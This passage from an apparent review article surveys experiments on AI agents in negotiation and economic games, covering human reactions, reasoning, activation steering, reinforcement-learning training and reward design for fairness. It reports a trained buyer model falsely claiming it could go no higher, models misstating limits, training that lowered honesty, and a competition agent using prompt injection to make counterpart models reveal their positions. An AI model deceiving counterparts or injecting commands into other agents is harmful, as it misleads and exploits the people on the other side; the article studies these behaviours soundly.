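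People offered less to the AI agent than to other people, but they were about as willing to accept unfair offers from the agent as from a person. In a third version of the experiment, the agent's earnings could go to another participant. People then accepted its unfair offers significantly more often, and reached agreement sooner, than when nobody benefited.

Most commercial agents act for a person or a company, so the third version is closer to how people will encounter them. People might accept lower offers from a firm's agent than from an agent that plays for nobody. But the beneficiary in the experiment was another participant, and people may feel less sympathy for a company.

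Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review had mixed results. In a repeated ultimatum game, Borthakur and colleagues found in 2025 that people more often rejected offers that gave them the smaller share when those offers came from an AI. Ozkes and colleagues found little overall difference in a one-shot game in 2024. In 2026, Chen and Huang had people acting as retailers negotiate with language models acting as suppliers. The results mostly resembled bargaining between people, but the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

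People may find it more acceptable to refuse an offer if a model makes it on someone's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, people judged it more appropriate to reject an ultimatum offer from a machine than one from a person. They judged a machine's refusal no differently from a person's.

People's beliefs about a model's ability may also affect how they bargain with it. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, the security writer Schneier quotes a paid experiment with a guessing game in which choosing zero is the equilibrium. Participants chose zero more often against language models than against people, and they explained this by citing the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, the models' willingness to cooperate. If people carry the same beliefs into bargaining, they might offer a model less because they expect it to accept any gain. This would fit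 the low offers in Osaka, but the guessing game did not involve negotiation.

All of these reactions depend on people knowing whether they face a person or a machine. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found no adverse reactions in economic games when people were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was making the decisions. Participants had difficulty telling the two apart. An AI agent that is not identified as one could therefore avoid the lower offers people make to machines.

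### What it would take to show exploitation

To show that reasoning models exploit people, an experiment would have to compare the same model with reasoning on and off against human counterparts. None of the experiments above did this. Such an experiment would also need people bargaining with each other in the same case, so that researchers could distinguish a model's skill from the advantage of an easy role. The participants should include ordinary customers as well as trained negotiators, and their pay should depend on the terms they get. Researchers should also assign both sides' reservation values.

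Such an experiment would have to be large. In the property sales, the confidence interval implies that students' shares varied with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 210 deals with reasoning on and 210 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of reasoning. If the effect were one point, about the size of GPT-5.4's improvement as a buyer of Amazon products, they would need more than 10,000 deals in total.

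## Does the hard bargaining come from reasoning, training or instructions?

The evidence is strongest for training. After about 30,000 practice negotiations, a small model without extended reasoning learned to take 84% of the surplus. Turning on reasoning in existing models changed their share by about five percentage points or less in negotiations over the same kinds of product. Instructions can also have large effects, but they raise profits mainly when they tell a model what to do, not just what attitude to take.

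### More steps, less cooperation

The best evidence that reasoning itself makes a model more selfish comes from a game without any bargaining. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in a group of four. Each player either keeps its points or puts them in a common pot, which is doubled and split equally, so a player gets back only half a point for each point it contributes. A player who cares only about its own points should keep them all, although everyone would end up with twice as much if everyone contributed.

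GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the researchers had it break the decision into sub-problems and work through them in order, cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

GPT-4o was used throughout, so differences in training cannot explain the fall. But the extra steps changed what the model reasoned about as well as how long it reasoned. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last of five was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That step already leans towards keeping its points. Fifteen steps about what the group would think of a free-rider might have produced a different result.

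The effect also varies widely between models. The table shows how often each one contributed in the one-round game.

| Comparison | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step and fifteen steps | 96 | 33 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Claude is the only reasoning model here that was tested with thinking both off and on, and its behavior hardly changed. The steep falls for OpenAI's o1 and Google's Thinking model may be due as much to how the companies trained them as to the thinking itself.

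### When the other side can refuse

In the public goods game, keeping everything is the best selfish choice whatever the other players do, but the best selfish offer in an ultimatum game depends on what the responder will refuse. The step experiment therefore gives little reason to expect longer reasoning to lower offers.

Li and Shirado's repeated version of the game is somewhat closer to bargaining, since players can respond to selfishness by contributing less. Groups played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But GPT-4o's contributions fell over the rounds, while o1's rose somewhat. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

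In this game, a reasoning model exploited a non-reasoning one, but its gains shrank as the other model adapted. In a negotiation, the counterpart can respond more strongly by walking away. That may be one reason GPT-5.4 got almost the same price with reasoning on or off.

### Textbook answers or selfish aims?

A model that keeps its points after long reasoning may be acting to gain points or repeating a solution from its training data. Economics textbooks solve both the public goods game and the ultimatum game, usually for players who care only about money. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, partly because the training data may have included the result that cooperation earns more in repeated games.

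A selfish proposer should offer more to people than to machines that accept anything, while one that is recalling backward induction will offer next to nothing to both. GPT-5 mini's advice to offer people 4% looks like recall. The DeepSeek distill offered people about half, which looks more like an attempt to get a deal. Neither selfishness nor recall explains why R1 and Claude with thinking on set higher thresholds as responders than their non-reasoning counterparts did.

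A better test would change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. If the pot in the public goods game grew fivefold instead of doubling, each contributed point would return 1.25 points to the player who gave it, and a selfish player would contribute everything. A model that still kept its points would probably be reciting the textbook answer.

### Changing generosity inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of generous choices inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that does not reason before it answers. They began by changing one word of the prompt in a dictator game over $100. The model gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish", and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

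They then compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts using a sparse autoencoder, which separates the activity into many features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. They selected the 2,048 features, about one in 4,000, that most consistently distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one.

The researchers tested whether these features affect giving by keeping the generous prompt but overwriting some features with their values under the selfish prompt. Overwriting 328 features associated with multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Overwriting 327 features associated with simpler judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, cut it by only 1.0 point.

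Finally, they combined the differences into a single direction and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + α · f

Here *h* is the original activity in one layer of the model, *f* points from selfish to generous, and *α* sets the strength of the steering. In the ultimatum game, a positive *α* raised both the model's offers and its minimum acceptable offer, and a negative *α* lowered both. In a trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way, and the recipient may return some of it. The average investment was 16.4% of the endowment without steering, 43.2% with *α* = 1 and 2.8% with *α* = −1. Steering hardly changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not just push all numbers up or down.

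With positive steering, Llama offered more and demanded more in the ultimatum game, as someone who dislikes inequality would. This looks more like a concern for fairness than altruism, because an altruist would offer more but also accept less, since a low offer leaves more for the other player. Of the reasoning models Li and Shirado tested, o1 and Gemini's Thinking model fit the pattern of negative steering. R1 and Claude do not, because they demanded more as responders, so a single scale from selfish to fair cannot describe them.

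Features linked to words such as "split" and "equal" mostly belonged to the group associated with multi-step reasoning, while features linked to self-interest appeared in both groups. This counts against the idea that deliberation is inherently selfish. But the researchers' list of fairness words included "half", "divide" and "50", and their reasoning tasks included school arithmetic, so some of these features may relate more to arithmetic division than to fairness. Llama answered with only a number, so the experiment did not test the effect of longer thinking.

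### A tournament that reasoning models won

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favorable evidence for reasoning in actual negotiations. It appears to be the Yale study that Newsroom America reported. Five models took part in 15,000 negotiations over used and new goods. The seller named the first price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides; the table covers the rest.

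| Model | Share as buyer (%) | Share as seller (%) | Seller's first price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 77.0 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 72.6 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 57.7 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 57.6 | 2.14 |

The top two are reasoning models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason, was the worst buyer. The models also differ in maker, size and cost, so the tournament cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

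o3 succeeded as a seller partly because it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then made larger concessions per round than any other seller. It closed 95.6% of the possible deals. All five models had the same instructions, which recommended aggressive opening offers, so the instructions alone do not explain why o3 opened so much higher. But a model does not need a long chain of thought to ask for triple its cost, and training could produce the same habit.

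As a buyer, o3 also got some sellers to accept deals that left them worse off than no deal. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. DeepSeek V3 did so in 0.5%, and o3 never did when selling to itself.

### Teaching a small model to haggle

Liu, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of training by comparing how one model negotiated over Amazon products before and after it was trained. They trained the model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, as a buyer against an untrained copy of itself. The buyer did not use extended reasoning, and its replies during training were limited to 300 tokens.

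They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each.
2. A program blocked any seller reply that broke the format or went below cost, so that the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes.
3. Each negotiation earned the reward described earlier, which reflects the buyer's share of the surplus.
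4. The algorithm compared each reward with the average for the same product. It made the buyer's choices more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below.

For the last step, Bergemann and colleagues, who used the same algorithm, calculate a score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the eight negotiations over a lamp earn 0.6 and four earn 0.2, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, without anyone having to identify which tactic made the difference.

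For some products, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal would have earned a negative reward. The buyer gradually learned to walk away from these negotiations.

Over 60 rounds of training, or 30,720 negotiations, the buyer went through four stages:

- **Rounds 0 to 12:** The untrained model had opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, which raised its share.
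- **Rounds 12 to 20:** It opened so low that sellers often refused to deal, and the talks dragged on.
- **Rounds 20 to 30:** It raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
- **Rounds 30 to 60:** It lowered its opening offers again but still closed about 90% of deals.

The reward explains why the deadlock did not last. Suppose a very low opening offer gets the buyer 80% of the surplus when there is a deal, but leads to a deal only a third of the time, while a moderate one gets 50% and leads to a deal nine times in ten. The average rewards are about 0.27 and 0.45, so training favors the moderate opening. The low opening is better only if the buyer learns to get more sellers to accept it.

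Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion, citing the steady deal rate and longer conversations. This evidence is thin. When a deal was possible, conversations ended up shorter than they had been during the deadlock. The buyer may instead have learned which sequences of prices the seller tends to accept. Testing the buyer without messages would help to settle this.

### From 0.013 to 0.766

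On new products, the buyer's average reward rose from 0.013 before training to 0.766 after, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. The buyer's share of the surplus on completed deals rose from 24% to 84%. Unlike GPT-5.4, the trained buyer exploited the small seller, as measured by the Nash benchmark.

The trained buyer did worse against a stronger seller that was not used in its training. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it closed 75% of deals and earned 0.408, or about 54% of the surplus per completed deal. GPT-5.4 earned only 0.182 as the buyer in the same position. The trained buyer had therefore learned more than how to exploit one seller's weaknesses, but it still needed a weak counterpart to get a lopsided split.

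The researchers also tested the buyer against a seller instructed to act sad and desperate. The buyer reached a deal in 77% of negotiations and earned 0.695, so it must have taken about nine tenths of the surplus in those deals. Its reward included no incentive to go easier on a desperate seller.

### Why another training experiment failed

Bergemann and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1.

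The table shows results against GPT-4.1 before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column is the share multiplied by the deal rate, which approximates the principal's average return.

| Model and role | Share on closed deals (%) | Deals closed (%) | Average return (% of surplus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22 → 41 → 20 | 70 → 86 → 70 | 16 → 35 → 14 |
| 8B seller | 33 → 61 → 32 | 80 → 70 → 78 | 26 → 43 → 25 |
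| 14B buyer | 23 → 45 → 22 | 97 → 72 → 96 | 23 → 32 → 21 |
| 14B seller | 39 → 58 → 40 | 97 → 49 → 99 | 38 → 29 → 40 |

Imitating R1 made every model a tougher bargainer, but the larger seller lost half of its deals, which hurt its principal. The imitation data included R1's reasoning as well as its offers, so the models could have become tougher by learning to reason like R1 or by copying its prices.

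Reinforcement learning then wiped out nearly all of these changes. The reward was

R = 0.5 · format + 0.5 · execution + 0.5 · consistency + surplus share

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The first two parts measure whether the model's commands are readable and run without errors. Bergemann and colleagues blame the last part, because failed talks earn no surplus share while a deal usually earns some, which pushes the model to close.

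This cannot be the whole explanation. The reward that Liu, Chen and colleagues used also gives nothing when talks fail, yet their buyer became much tougher. Reinforcement learning lowered the average return in three of the four rows, so a drive to maximize the surplus share does not explain the change.

The consistency part of the reward may have favored giving in early. A model loses 0.25 if it accepts a worse offer than one it refused earlier, and another 0.25 if it proposes worse terms than ones the counterpart has already rejected. Each penalty is worth a quarter of the surplus. A model that accepts the first tolerable offer never incurs the first penalty. Training the same models without the consistency part would test this explanation.

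### Did training teach the models to lie?

In at least one conversation, a trained buyer bargained harder than an untrained one and misstated its limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues published two negotiations over the same cologne, in which the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained buyer truthfully said that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, rose to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher", although it could have paid $26 more. The seller accepted, and the buyer got 79% of the surplus.

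The seller had also misstated its limit without any such training, claiming it could not go below $30 when its cost was $23.24.

The trained buyer's instructions may also have contributed to its hard bargaining. They included a sample reply in which a buyer says it is short of money and asks to buy an apple for $10. The trained buyer opened the cologne negotiation with nearly the same words and the same price. It seems to have taken the line from its instructions, and training may have made it more likely to do so.

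In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, training for profit lowered a small model's honesty score. This is better evidence about honesty than the studies by Liu, Chen and colleagues, who did not count false claims across their negotiations, and by Bergemann and colleagues, who did not measure honesty.

### Warm and dominant prompts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran the largest test of instructions, a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions differed. Each agent faced every other agent in negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan later reported a total of more than 180,000 in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (June 2026).

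GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. The researchers then estimated

outcome = β₀ + β₁ · warmth + β₂ · dominance + error

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got less from each one. In the lease and job negotiations, they still earned more overall because of the extra deals. Agents with dominant prompts got more from each deal but created less joint value with their counterparts. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents were also more likely to reach no deal.

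These are correlations, because the participants chose what to write. Someone who thinks to ask for empathy may also write clearer instructions about prices.

The prompt with the best combined results told the agent to prepare before negotiating by working through its own goals, the value of each item, its price range and walkaway point, the counterpart's likely priorities, and a choice of strategy. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created. This result is evidence for the effect of reasoning as much as of instructions, because the prompt made a non-reasoning model think step by step. But it comes from a single entry, whose prompt also included safeguards to stop counterparts from extracting the agent's plans.

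A person designed the agent that claimed the most value to exploit its counterparts deliberately. It used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that another model obeys them, to get counterparts to reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them whenever they offered worse terms than they had revealed. Counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition.

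### Aggressive instructions that did not pay

In Anthropic's Project Deal, people who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did not get measurably better results. In Project Swap, instructions also mattered less than the choice of model.

The Amazon product negotiations show that a model can follow an aggressive instruction and still earn less. Liu, Chen and colleagues added a short personality description to their untrained seller's prompt. The table shows its results against GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. The last column gives the seller's average share, counting failed talks as zero, which is the deal rate minus the buyer's average reward.

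| Instruction to the seller | Deals closed (%) | Seller's average return (% of surplus) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 52 |
| Be sad and desperate | 89 | 51 |
| Be insulting and threatening | 64 | 41 |
| Refuse almost every offer | 7 | 4 |

(The study's main text gives lower rewards for GPT-5.4 than its appendix does in the last two cases. Those figures would put the seller at about 51% and 7%.)

The stubborn seller did as it was told and lost more than four fifths of its income. Begging made almost no difference.

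### Why the results on instructions disagree

Some instructions specify actions, and others specify only an attitude. The rewritten advice that helped GPT-5 in the TERMS-Bench experiments specified how to open and how to concede. An instruction like "Be aggressive" leaves the model to work out what to do, and the model may change its tone more than its prices. The word "selfish" also describes an attitude, and it had a large effect on Llama, but that was in a dictator game, where the only way to be selfish is to give less.

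Studies also count failed talks differently. Dominance looks profitable among completed deals in the MIT competition. Counting failed talks as zero can erase this advantage, as it did for the stubborn seller.

Project Deal may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Opus sellers' $2.68 price advantage over Haiku sellers had a p-value of 0.030, which implies a standard error of about $1.20. With similar precision, an instruction would have had to change prices by about $2.40 for the effect to be statistically significant. The MIT competition was large enough to detect much smaller differences.

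Instructions can also work by changing what a model believes about the other side. In the ultimatum games of Yadav and colleagues, models played more consistently and closer to human norms when they had to consider what their counterpart believed and wanted. A proposer told to be greedy could offer 10% or 40%, depending on whether it expects a low offer to offend.

### Weighing the three explanations

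The case for training is strongest because one experiment changed a model's training while keeping its size, instructions and style of reasoning the same. The model's share on completed deals rose by 60 percentage points. None of the tests that switched reasoning on and off produced a change nearly as large. Training would also explain why bargaining styles differed so much between models from different companies in Affonso's games.

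This shows that training can produce a hard bargainer, but the developers of GPT-5 mini and o3 have not published enough about those models' training to show whether it made them bargain hard. Most reasoning models were trained on mathematics and code, where rewarding correct answers does not directly favor low offers. But such training may teach a model to treat any task with numbers as a maximization problem.

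Reasoning seems to help models pursue a goal more than it gives them one. It makes selfish play more likely in games where the best selfish move is obvious, and it helps models close deals and stay within budget. Instructions can give a model its goal, or a tactic such as prompt injection that it would probably not have used by default.

### What could a fairer model be trained to do?

If training produces hard bargaining, a different reward should be able to produce fairer bargaining. Researchers assign both sides' limits in training, so they can reward a model for reaching the Nash solution. When only the price is at stake and the model's share of the surplus is *x*, a suitable reward is

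R = 4x(1 − x)

An even split would earn 1, and failed talks would earn 0. The trained Amazon buyer's share of 84% would earn 0.54, while GPT-5.4's 44% would earn 0.99. In talks over several issues, the reward could be the product of the two sides' gains divided by the largest possible product. In the earlier example with issues X and Y, halving both issues would earn 0.51, the trade in which A takes X and 40% of Y would earn 0.70, and the even trade would earn 1. This reward would give the model a reason both to find the good trade and to share the gains.

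Few principals would choose an agent that gives up money it could have kept. A compromise is to reward the model's own share up to one half and nothing beyond that:

R = min(2x, 1)

This reward still gives the model good reason to resist a tough counterpart, but no reason to exploit a weak one. In real negotiations, however, the model would have to guess the other side's limit, so a counterpart that convincingly exaggerated its costs could get more than half.

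Rewarding the counterpart's satisfaction would be simpler, because it doesn't require knowledge of limits. The MIT competition included satisfaction in its scoring, which kept the agent that used prompt injection from winning overall. But people in Project Deal rated deals made by the stronger and weaker models as almost equally fair, even though the stronger model got better prices, so a model trained for satisfaction might learn to leave people satisfied with bad deals.

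The reward needs a separate term for honesty, since a model can reach an even split by lying. Training software could compare every stated limit with the assigned one and subtract points for a false claim, such as the $30 maximum for the cologne. But if the penalty covered only outright falsehoods, the model might switch to misleading suggestions, such as calling $30 the going rate. Those would be harder to penalize consistently, because the judges in the rice and bread experiment disagreed about the line between such remarks and lies.
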